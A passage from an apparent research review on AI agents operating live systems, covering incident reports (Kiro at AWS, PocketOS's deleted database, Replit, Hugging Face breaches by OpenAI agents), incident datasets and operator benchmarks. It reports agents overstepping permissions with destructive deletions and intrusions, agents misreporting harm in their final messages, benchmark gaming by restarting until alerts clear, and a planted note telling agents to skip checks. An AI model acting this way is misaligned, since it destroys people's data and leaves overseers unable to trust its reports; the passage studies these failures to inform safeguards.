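L3Harris, the main suspect in the FAA's investigation, held the evidence, and the same could happen after a failure that did involve an AI agent. FOX 4's *FAA ground stop* reports that L3Harris collected the two routers itself and took them to its headquarters in Florida for testing. FedScoop's *FAA, FBI investigating router responsible for nationwide ground stop* reports that FAA staff and engineers from the router makers took part, and that Duffy asked the FBI to send agents to make sure the review was done properly. Nearly three weeks after the failure, Duffy told senators that L3Harris still hadn't handed over the network's logs. L3Harris said that FAA officials had been able to read them at its headquarters since 14 November.

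Physical measurements can't fill this gap, because they can show when a breaker opened but not whether a relay, an operator or an AI agent gave the command. Logs may not show this either if an agent uses an engineer's credentials, because its commands then look like the engineer's. People's records can also be unreliable. A FirstEnergy operator's 2003 log suggests that he knew about the alarm failure at 14:14, but the task force warned that someone may have written the entry later.

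Replaying the event is also less useful with an AI agent. Replaying the Blue Cut recordings reproduced the inverter's mistake because the inverter responds the same way to the same wave. An agent may act differently when it receives the same prompt twice, so a replay can show that the agent could have caused the damage, but not whether it did.

Investigators would therefore need a record, made at the time, of the model version, the information the agent received, each command it sent and the system's response. Each agent needs its own credentials, and the log has to be stored where neither the agent nor the company running it can alter it. To rule out an agent's involvement, investigators would also need a complete list of the agents with access to the system, since an unlisted agent could have acted under someone else's name. Without these records, a company could blame an employee's mistake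 on an agent, or the reverse, and nobody could disprove it.

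## Case reports of AI agents with access to live systems

Since 2025, public reports have described AI agents deleting databases, sending money by mistake and entering other organisations' systems. These reports are the only direct record of AI agents causing damage. Most come from journalists, angry customers and companies with an interest in protecting their products. They can show how agents fail, but not how often, because there is no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

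These case reports also contain many errors. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 reports with the most detailed source for each, using AI agents for most of the checking. They corrected 76 reports, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name, and couldn't confirm another seven. Two reports contradicted their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

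### Kiro at AWS, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers let Kiro change a live system in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of resources the system ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS reportedly gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

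Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no alternative to the 13-hour figure.

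An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the event interrupted a single service, "not AWS generally", though some headlines wrongly suggested a general outage. The much larger AWS outage of October 2025 was a separate event and involved no AI agent. Cost Explorer is close to the reporting dashboards at the bottom of the earlier ranking of systems. The damage was small because of what the agent deleted, and deleting an identity system could have been disastrous.

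On the published accounts, the outage required both the engineer's broad permissions and Kiro's decision to delete a live environment. The control plane would have blocked the deletion if the engineer had held narrower permissions, whatever Kiro decided. Working by hand with the same broad permissions, the engineer would have caused the outage only by deciding to delete the environment. User error and AI failure can therefore both be causes, although Amazon treats them as alternatives.

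The two accounts leave open whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting, so either someone had turned the requests off or someone approved this one. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests the requests were off. If someone did approve the deletion, the case is closer to Citigroup's, where the trader clicked through the warnings.

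In retelling the incident, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off. The Decoder reported that the engineers didn't need a sign-off in the first place, and the published evidence supports only this account. The difference matters because an agent that gets around a check is more worrying than one that is never subject to one.

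The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false", but The Decoder relays a narrower denial, that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". The report and the narrower denial can both be true if something failed internally. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, which makes sense whichever side is right about the cause.

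### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page.

The company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. He says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live data, and a single request deleted it in nine seconds.

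Crane and Abdelwahab describe the same token in ways that seem to conflict because it gave the agent more access than Crane created it for. Crane says he created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that the agent found it in a file unrelated to the task. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a long-lived token with access to the customer's entire account.

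Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions were available, but admits that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. He also admits that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. These admissions are better evidence than either side's complaints about the other because they embarrass Railway.

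Crane believed the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster. By 30 April, both Crane and Railway were saying the data was back (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane's first post, which described a permanent loss, had more than 6.8 million views, and many people will have read only that post.

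Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, too late to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. With the delay in place, the agent would still have made the same mistake and the service would still have gone down, but someone could have undone the deletion before the rental companies opened on Saturday.

The "confession" in Crane's title is limited evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. When he asked it for a reason, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane can check the list against the instructions he gave. The guess is harder to trust, since the model produced that explanation afterwards and nobody can check it against what happened inside the model. By contrast, when Wang, Alam and colleagues ran agents in mock-ups of real incidents,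 one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### Replit and other wrong targets

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications. In July 2025, the agent deleted the production database of a customer's company, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The user had told the agent many times not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

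The incident report attributes the failure to a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this explanation with two offline copies of a mock application. The routine tests that a programmer runs after fixing a bug used the production database in one copy and a temporary database in the other. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with a separate one. Because the mock application fills in details missing from the incident report, the results are better evidence that sharing a database is dangerous than of exactly what happened at Replit.

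The researchers also ran two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, through the mock-up with the shared database. Neither deleted anything in three attempts, and both asked for permission because of the freeze. This is encouraging, but three attempts are too few to rule out a failure that happens one time in five.

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's live system. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a file listing the resources it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on the list. If the file is out of date or describes another system, a command meant to remove unwanted resources can delete the live ones, and the command looks the same either way. Wang, Alam and colleagues classify the case as an action on the wrong target and based their mock-up of it on an old file.

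The owner, Alexey Grigorev, blames himself in the title of his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. Crane blames his suppliers, and Amazon blames its engineer's permissions. The three cases have much in common, which suggests that where the blame is placed depends more on who is writing than on the failure.

An agent can also get an amount wrong. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, sent tokens to a stranger on X, apparently because an amount was in the wrong unit. Press reports valued the tokens at between $250,000 and $442,000. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake, but hard limits stopped much of that order. In the mock-up of the wallet case, a current OpenAI model made no such overpayment in 60 sessions, while an older and weaker model did, so better models may make some of these mistakes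 less common. A cap on each payment would have protected against large overpayments with either model.

### Unauthorised entries by laboratories' agents

The agents in the cases above damaged their own users' systems. In 2026, AI laboratories also disclosed that their agents had entered the systems of outsiders who had never agreed to contact with an agent.

The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from everything else. The research organisation METR later read the agents' messages and records and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Without being directed to by anyone, the agents reached internal datasets and service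 credentials and moved into several of Hugging Face's internal computer clusters.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Because Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, a plan that relied on OpenAI to notice and step in would have failed.

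Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The earliest breach happened three to four months before the disclosure, though Anthropic may have learned of it before telling the public.

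In September the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Wang, Alam and colleagues built a mock portal with a restricted area to test this case. Agents running on five current models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, so the incident in Australia probably wasn't a rare accident.

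The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases arose in security tests, where a laboratory asks its agents to break into systems, so they provide little evidence of how an agent that installs patches or pays invoices would behave. But they do give reason to doubt that an organisation can work out what an agent can reach from the permissions it has granted. In these tests the agents went well beyond what anyone meant to allow, and in the PocketOS case an ordinary coding agent did the same with a token it found in a file.

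The Hugging Face case also has better evidence than most of the others. The victim, the company responsible and an outside investigator all published accounts, and the investigator could read what the agents had written to one another.

### Datasets of agent incidents

Several research groups have collected cases like these, and their totals differ widely because they count different things. The most useful count for AI agents comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues. In 72 of their 244 verified incidents, the agent's own choice caused real harm outside a test or demonstration, and the incident met their other criteria. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72. The most common harm was data loss (32 cases). The two most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and taking a drastic step that a human process would have checked or limited (21 cases).

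*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 487 records. It includes 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. But the registry also covers machines, such as robots, that don't run on generative AI. Generative systems that took an action themselves account for 38 failures, 34 of them harmful, so 92 is more than double the number of failures by AI agents in the sense used here.

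The registry also shows real harm in 54 per cent of the records of fully autonomous generative agents, compared with 8 per cent for those that needed approval. This difference mostly reflects how each record became public, so it is not strong evidence for requiring approval. Most records of agents that needed approval come from researchers who found a weakness and reported it before anyone was hurt, while many records of fully autonomous agents come from real-world events.

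In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 16,586 posts about coding tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users report faults, and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved lost data. People rarely post about trivial problems, so the true share of serious failures is probably lower.

In one of their cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud resources for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated other services. Unlike at PocketOS, nothing broke, so nobody checked. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

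The collection by Wang, Zhu and colleagues has 695 incidents, but their definition of an agent is broad enough to include a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. Their work is more useful for showing how much the public catalogues miss. They compared the incidents with "agent" in the title in two catalogues, 20 in one and 16 in the other. Only six of the 30 distinct incidents appeared in both.

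The overlap between the two catalogues can be used to estimate the total number of incidents, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the catalogues had collected their incidents independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or 53, and 23 would be in neither catalogue. But both rely heavily on the press and tend to include the same well-known incidents, which would make the true number higher. The estimate also rests on only six matches, and it doesn't cover incidents that companies did not disclose.

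*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, gives a larger count of 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products to companies worried about such damage, so the count is best treated as a lead to further cases until someone independent has checked them. Kumar and colleagues have a similar commercial interest, because their employer sells security products for agents, but they disclose it and publish their rules for including a case. The totals can't be added together because the best-known incidents appear in several collections.

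None of these datasets gives a failure rate, because they don't include the number of tasks agents carried out. 62 harmful incidents would be about one in 16,000 if agents had carried out a million tasks on live systems, but one in 16 million if they had carried out a billion. Usage data could supply the number of tasks, at least for some companies' agents. Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Incidents without an attacker in the collection by Wang, Alam and colleagues rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but companies were also using more agents, and journalists had learned to look for these stories.

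The datasets also contain little information on the properties that matter most for deciding how much authority to give an agent. Kumar and colleagues found too little information to analyse reversibility, the agent's level of authority or the size of financial losses. In 390 of their 487 records, the sources didn't show whether any safeguard had worked.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main cases by reach, reversibility and the control that would most likely have prevented or limited the damage. The last column is a judgement, and in several cases another control would have worked as well.

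| Case | Reach | Reversibility | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | One cost-reporting service in one region | Interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours | Narrower permissions or a second person's approval |
| PocketOS | One company and the rental firms using its software | Data back within six days | A token limited to its purpose, or a delay before deletion |
| Replit | One company's database | Depends on having a separate copy | A production database outside the agent's reach |
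| DataTalks.Club | One organisation's live system | Depends on having a separate copy | Approval before deleting live resources |
| Lobstar Wilde | One cryptocurrency wallet | Only if the recipient returns the money | A cap on each payment |
| Hugging Face | Several internal clusters at another company | Passwords can be changed, but copied data stays copied | Isolation that works, and faster detection |
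| Anthropic's tests | Three outside organisations | Depends on what the models changed or copied | Correctly configured isolation |
| Australian health portals | Government portals | Nobody can undo the disclosure of restricted data | A block on restricted areas |

Most of these agents did less damage than the blackouts and cloud outages. The deletions mostly stayed within one organisation, and none of the cases set off a cascading failure. The Hugging Face attack was larger than the others and comes closest to a common-mode failure, because hundreds of agents with similar designs and the same impossible task went wrong together.

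Most of the missing controls are long established, such as limited credentials, separate test systems and spending caps. Instructions to the agent were much less effective. Replit's user had repeated the rule against changes, and written rules prohibited Crane's agent from running destructive commands. In the mock-ups by Wang, Alam and colleagues that the models failed most often, harm still occurred in 67 to 80 per cent of sessions when the user's message restated the rule.

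Approval looks much more effective in the same research. When a simulated user had to confirm each risky action, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. But the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired or clicked through a warning, so it was a far better approver than the Citigroup trader. One model also finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26 per cent) when approval was required, compared with 40 per cent when it ran without any defence.

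Agents have made payments, but only outside the core of the financial system. Wang, Alam and colleagues list ten incidents in payments and trading. The Lobstar Wilde transfer moved real money through a cryptocurrency wallet, but no agent in these cases released payments between banks or flooded an exchange with orders.

None of the cases in the table reached physical equipment. The ten settings that Wang, Alam and colleagues use to sort their incidents don't include industrial control. The registry has 44 records of machines that act in the physical world, 43 of them harmful, but those machines don't run on generative AI and so aren't AI agents in the sense used here. The lack of cases in which an agent reached physical equipment is only slightly reassuring, because few operators may have given an agent that kind of access yet, and an operator that had a near miss would have little reason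 to publish it.

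## Controlled experiments and simulations with AI agents as operators

Researchers who build a mock system know exactly which faults it contains. They can give the same problem to several agents, repeat it as often as their budget allows, and count the successes that case reports leave out. They can also change one thing at a time to find out what caused a failure. But mock systems are much simpler than real ones, and the results quickly go out of date. Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a study published in May 2026, and by November another researcher was testing Sonnet 5.5.

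### Repairing a broken cloud service

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the work of an on-call engineer. It starts a working application, such as a mock social network, on a cluster of machines, sends it simulated user traffic, and then breaks something. In one problem, it gives a service the wrong network port, so user requests fail. The agent can read logs, measurements and settings, and can run commands that change the cluster. It submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the fault.

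A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about it. Its grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sample diagnoses. A separate program grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks from 2025, also inject faults into running applications, but Clark and colleagues describe flaws in both. AIOpsLab scores detection, location, diagnosis and repair as separate tasks, although an engineer has to do them in sequence. In both benchmarks, the program that causes the fault runs where the agent can find it and switch it off. An agent can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting things until the alert clears, without fixing the defect. Clark and colleagues have their own benchmark to promote, but one of them was the lead author on AIOpsLab, which makes the criticism more credible.

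The researchers ran each agent three times on each of 90 problems, then repeated the runs with "noise", meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault. The table shows the percentage of the 270 runs that succeeded, first without noise and then with it. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. Stratus is a specialist agent that several of the researchers helped to build.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
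|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6, then 62.6 | 75.6, then 76.3 | 60.7, then 53.7 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5, then 51.5 | 78.5, then 61.1 | 54.8, then 39.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0, then 59.3 | 63.7, then 61.9 | 53.3, then 45.9 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4, then 38.1 | 40.4, then 41.9 | 27.4, then 26.7 |

Noise made the agents worse at diagnosing faults because they tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. Some found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it didn't fit the explanation they had already chosen.

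The agents did much worse on 13 problems of new kinds. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 61 per cent of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28 per cent of the new ones. The new problems include metastable failures, the kind of self-sustaining overload that prolonged the AWS outage of October 2025. No agent identified both conditions that combined to cause such a failure. In another problem, where a machine's disk returned occasional errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application every time and never suggested checking the disk.

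Agents also repaired between 22 and 62 per cent of the failures they had first misdiagnosed. Sometimes they noticed that the fault persisted and revised the diagnosis. At other times they applied a familiar remedy that happened to work. This is less reassuring, because the same remedy may do harm when similar symptoms have a different cause.

The main results cover success, time and computing cost, so they are weak evidence about damage. An agent that restarts five healthy services before fixing the broken one gets the same mark as one that fixes the fault directly, provided everything is healthy at the end.

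### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures side effects. Each run lasts 90 minutes, with about 60 faults in the first hour and about six active at once. The agent wakes every two minutes and sees all the alerts so far. Most faults disappear after 4 to 12 minutes, so a slow repair gets no credit.

For each fault, an agent earns a third of the marks for linking the alerts to an incident, a third for finding the cause, and a third for making the repair. Attempting a forbidden action, such as deleting the application's whole workspace, halves the score for the run, but no agent attempted one.

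Two further measures cover side effects. One is the share of an agent's actions that fall outside the area affected by the fault it is working on. The other is harm to users, which is the number of failed or very slow requests as a percentage of the number in a run with the same faults and no agent. If 10,000 requests go wrong without an agent and 15,000 with one, the figure is 150 per cent.

The table shows some of the results. Each row averages three runs, one on each of three applications.

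| Method | Model | Score out of 100 | Actions outside the affected area | Harm to users (no agent = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.4% | 92% |
| Runbook | None | 33.5 | 2.8% | 111% |
| Orbit | Kimi K2.5 | 25.6 | Took no action | 93% |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 1.5% | 151% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 10.4% | 86% |
| ReAct | GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3 | 34.9% | 101% |
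| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3 | 0% | 81% |
| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 8.1 | 17.1% | 132% |

Keep-agent had the best score of the ten methods. It groups the alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once each time it wakes. Runbook, which is conventional automation that uses a fixed table to match each alert to an action, came second. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults. The agents that acted usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. In one case, Claude Code made three failed attempts before it rolled back a bad update. The rollback came two minutes before the fault expired, which was too late to count.

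With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine AI methods left users worse off than they would have been with no agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, and by less than 1 per cent. The headline score does not measure harm to users, so a company choosing by score would pick RAG with Kimi K2.5 over Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Luna, even though users had nearly twice as much trouble under RAG.

The harm figures are rough, however. Orbit took no action, yet its harm figure was 93 per cent with one model and 99 per cent with the other, so chance alone can move the figure by about seven points, and perhaps by much more. Another method, OpsMem, had the lowest harm in the study, 77 per cent, without repairing any faults. This may not be pure luck, because restarting a service can briefly help users, but three runs per row are too few to tell. Keep-agent's 92 per cent is therefore not evidence that it helped users.

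Sixty faults an hour is also far more than a normal service has. ReAct, a simple agent that observes and acts in a loop, repaired 0.6 per cent of faults in the 90-minute runs. It repaired half when Tian and colleagues gave it only five faults and left each one in place until the end. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the lighter load may not explain the whole improvement.

Unwanted actions also occur outside repair work. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI model in a simulation had taken harmful actions that nobody had requested and that were outside its assigned task.

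### RAND's simulations of a power grid

Adding more capable operators to a grid can make the whole grid perform worse, at least in a simple model. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated this for RAND, a US research organisation, in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. The simulation used no AI agents. Some operators generate power and others buy it for consumers. Each tries to raise its own payoff, which falls sharply if total supply and demand don't match.

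At each step the program picks one operator at random and lets it change how much it generates or buys. The operator usually chooses an option with a high payoff but occasionally chooses a bad one. An "AI-enabled" operator can choose any amount, while an ordinary operator can only choose an amount close to its current amount.

The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting. With one AI-enabled generator and one AI-enabled buyer, the grid's performance improved slowly and steadily. With ten or twelve of each, it improved much faster, but more simulations later dropped to a far lower level. The paper is inconsistent about whether six of each was still safe.

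The working paper attributes the slump to large mistakes by AI-enabled operators, which operators without AI can correct only slowly. Suppose an AI-enabled generator that should produce 100 megawatts (MW) jumps to 300 by mistake. If operators without AI can change their output by only 5 MW a turn, they need 40 turns to absorb the extra 200 MW. Another AI-enabled operator could correct the error at once, but it could also make a large mistake of its own. Mistakes by operators without AI are never larger than 5 MW, so the next operator can easily correct them. RAND's plain-language summary instead says that operators without AI "struggled to make sense of" the others' unexpected moves, but the simulated operators don't try to make sense of anything.

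The slump therefore came from the freedom to make large changes, since giving operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger tendency to pick the best option didn't cause one. When the researchers restricted AI-enabled operators to small changes too, the grid avoided the slump but lost some of the benefit. It settled at a stable level of about −970,000 on the model's scale, where zero is best, compared with −4.5 million in the slump and about −15,000 with only a few AI-enabled operators.

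This is a reasonable argument for limiting how much an agent may change at once, but weak evidence about real grids. The working paper had not gone through formal peer review, the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and they warn that the finding may be specific to one algorithm.

### Checking grid commands before they run

Even a small change can overload a power line that is already near its limit. A program called a power-flow check can catch this by calculating the flows and voltages an action would produce and blocking the action if any would exceed a limit.

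In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tried such a check on a small standard test grid. A random generator stood in for a language model under attack, and in 500 trials it proposed 421 unsafe actions, such as disconnecting a line that other lines couldn't replace. The check blocked all 421, and 95 per cent of its decisions took less than half a millisecond. But Rafy decided which actions were unsafe using the same grid model as the check, so a correctly written check would almost certainly block them all. Rafy also set the rate of unsafe proposals, so it isn't an estimate of how often a language model would make them.

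Rafy's tests with wrong data are more informative. When the lines could carry 20 per cent less than the figure used in the check, the check let through 30 per cent of the unsafe actions. When the measured demand at each point was wrong by up to 20 per cent, the check let through about 6 per cent.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested real language models on a simulated local power network with 26 solar plants. The agent receives requests from some of the plants to export more power, which raises the voltage and may push it over the legal limit. It can approve a request in full or in part, reject it or refer it to a person. On 4 November 2026, Xia ran Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 through a total of 1,500 episodes for $61.

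In some episodes, an attacker had falsified the solar plants' readings. In others, the company's records were wrong about which of the network's three phases a plant was connected to. When the readings were false, a simple script that trusted the data approved all 29 unsafe requests. The language models did far better because they usually compared the readings with customers' electricity meters, which the attacker didn't control. The table combines the results for the three models.

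| Problem with the data | Unsafe requests | Violations by agents alone | Violations with an enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| False readings and a planted note that checking is unnecessary | 87 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong records | 69 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 330 | 8 (2.4%) | 1 (0.3%) |

Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68 to 76 per cent of the power requested, even when all the data was correct and the requests were safe. The trusting script released 96 per cent with the enforced check in place.

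The enforced check in the table improved on an ordinary power-flow check by also using independent meter readings and a small trial change. In a larger test without language models, an ordinary check approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests when its data was correct and 95 per cent when readings were falsified. The improved check approved 3 per cent under the same attack, though it rejected 22 per cent of safe requests when the data was correct. Attackers who knew how the improved check worked got 20 per cent of unsafe requests past it.

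The ordinary check failed because it relied on the same false readings as the operator, a common-mode failure. At Citigroup, a failed price feed likewise affected both the trader and one of the automatic checks. An organisation that puts a check in front of an agent should therefore ask where the check gets its data.

Xia also tested whether the check had to be compulsory. When it was optional, Haiku used it in 93 per cent of episodes and Sonnet in 100 per cent. Making it compulsory didn't help these models. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe requests when the check was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, nearly all from requests that the check had wrongly passed. Compulsory checking did help with a script that never chose to use the check, which caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory.

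These violations were small. The one that got past the enforced check raised the voltage to 5.24 per cent above normal, and the limit is 5 per cent. Xia deliberately chose requests close to the limit, so ordinary requests should be easier to judge. The experiment didn't test whether a violation could lead to a cascading failure.

### Payments and markets

In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested ChatGPT as a bank's cash manager. A bank needs money in its central bank account to make large payments, so the manager has to decide which to send now and which to hold. In a hypothetical case, a bank has $10 million and two routine payments of $3 million waiting, and may soon need to make an urgent payment of $8 million. If it sends both routine payments now and then has to make the urgent one, it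 will be $4 million short.

The researchers gave the model scenarios with sudden shortages and competing payments. Without special training, it kept money in reserve, put urgent payments first and balanced delay against the amount of money tied up, much as a prudent human manager would. But the model only made recommendations in a simulation, so the results don't show that an agent could safely release thousands of real payments, especially on a system like Fedwire, where a completed payment is irrevocable.

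Trading programs can also do harm without making a mistake. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated programs that learn by trial and error. Each program decides only how much to trade, and none is a language model. Every program has private information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on it, the price soon reflects the information and none of them earns much. Each earns more when they all hold back, but each then has an incentive to trade more than the others.

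The programs learned to trade less heavily and earned more than they would have by competing, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. In markets with little random trading, an unusual price was a sign that one of them had traded heavily. The others learned to respond by trading heavily too, which made cheating unprofitable.

In noisier markets, the programs traded cautiously for a less sophisticated reason. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck tended not to try another, so it never learned that such trades were profitable on average. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all came to trade cautiously.

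The simulated market is highly stylised. It has one asset and a few similar traders, and the programs train for a very large number of rounds under fixed conditions. Real traders use different methods and face changing markets. The study shows that programs can collude without an agreement, but not how often they do.

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that language models trading in a simulated stock market consistently followed the strategies in their prompts, and warned that similar prompts could make many traders act alike. Neither market study shows how such traders would behave in a panic like the Flash Crash of 2010.

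### What carries over to live systems

A score depends heavily on the model and on how hard the researchers made the problems. With Codex, harm fell from 132 per cent of the no-agent level to 86 per cent when Tian and colleagues replaced Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and a newer model could change the figure again. An explanation of why something failed stays useful for longer than a score. For example, a check that uses the same data as the agent will share its errors, whichever model the agent uses and whatever the size of the grid.

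Some simplifications make agents look worse than they would on an ordinary day, such as sixty faults an hour or requests chosen to sit near a voltage limit. Others make the agents' work easier than it would be in a real system. The three applications in SRE-Marathon have between 11 and 41 services, while the AWS database that failed in October 2025 is one of a group of services that each have hundreds of thousands of address records. A mock company also lacks the forgotten systems that a real one may depend on, such as a server that runs the payroll once a month.

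More realistic tests are planned for power grids. According to AZoM, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, will work with AWS to test AI tools for grid operators in its control-room facility. The announcement contains no results.

### A longer and quieter test

An agent on a live system would spend most of its time watching equipment that works. The cloud and grid experiments almost constantly give the agent a fault or a request to handle, so they can't show how often it would interfere with a healthy system.

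In a hypothetical company, an agent checks a service every two minutes, or 720 times a day. A real fault occurs once every ten days, and the agent always fixes it, which saves 30 minutes of downtime. But once in every 1,000 checks, it takes an unnecessary action that causes five minutes of downtime. Over ten days, its 7,200 checks lead to about 36 minutes of downtime, six more than it saves. The company would be better off without the agent, even if the agent scored 100 per cent on SREGym.

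There is some reason to worry about this. Keep-agent, the best performer in SRE-Marathon, took 69 actions with Kimi K2.5, and 46 per cent of them targeted services that weren't the source of any active fault. About six faults were active at a time, whereas on a quiet day there would be almost none.

A better experiment would run an agent for weeks on a mock system where faults are rare, and measure the harm the agent prevents minus the harm it causes. Researchers would run the same schedule with no agent and with a conventional runbook, and repeat every run, since Orbit's figures show how much harm to users can vary by chance. Some runs should include wrong data, and some should use real people as approvers.

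Experiments need to run long enough to reveal rare mistakes. Xia's result of no violations in 174 unsafe requests is consistent with a true violation rate of about 2 per cent. An agent that checks a system every two minutes makes 10,000 decisions in two weeks.

Model charges needn't prevent this. Tian and colleagues spent less than $8 on each 90-minute run, so a month of continuous operation at that rate would cost less than $4,000.

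## Usage data and surveys: how much autonomy deployed agents have

Experiments can measure how well an agent repairs a fault, but evidence on how many organisations would let it try on a live system comes from logs and surveys. Companies that sell AI agents log what the agents do, and researchers and regulators survey firms about the agents they use. Logs record behaviour that people might forget or not admit, but the company that holds them decides what to publish. Survey answers depend on what each respondent takes "agent" and "autonomy" to mean.

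### One company's logs

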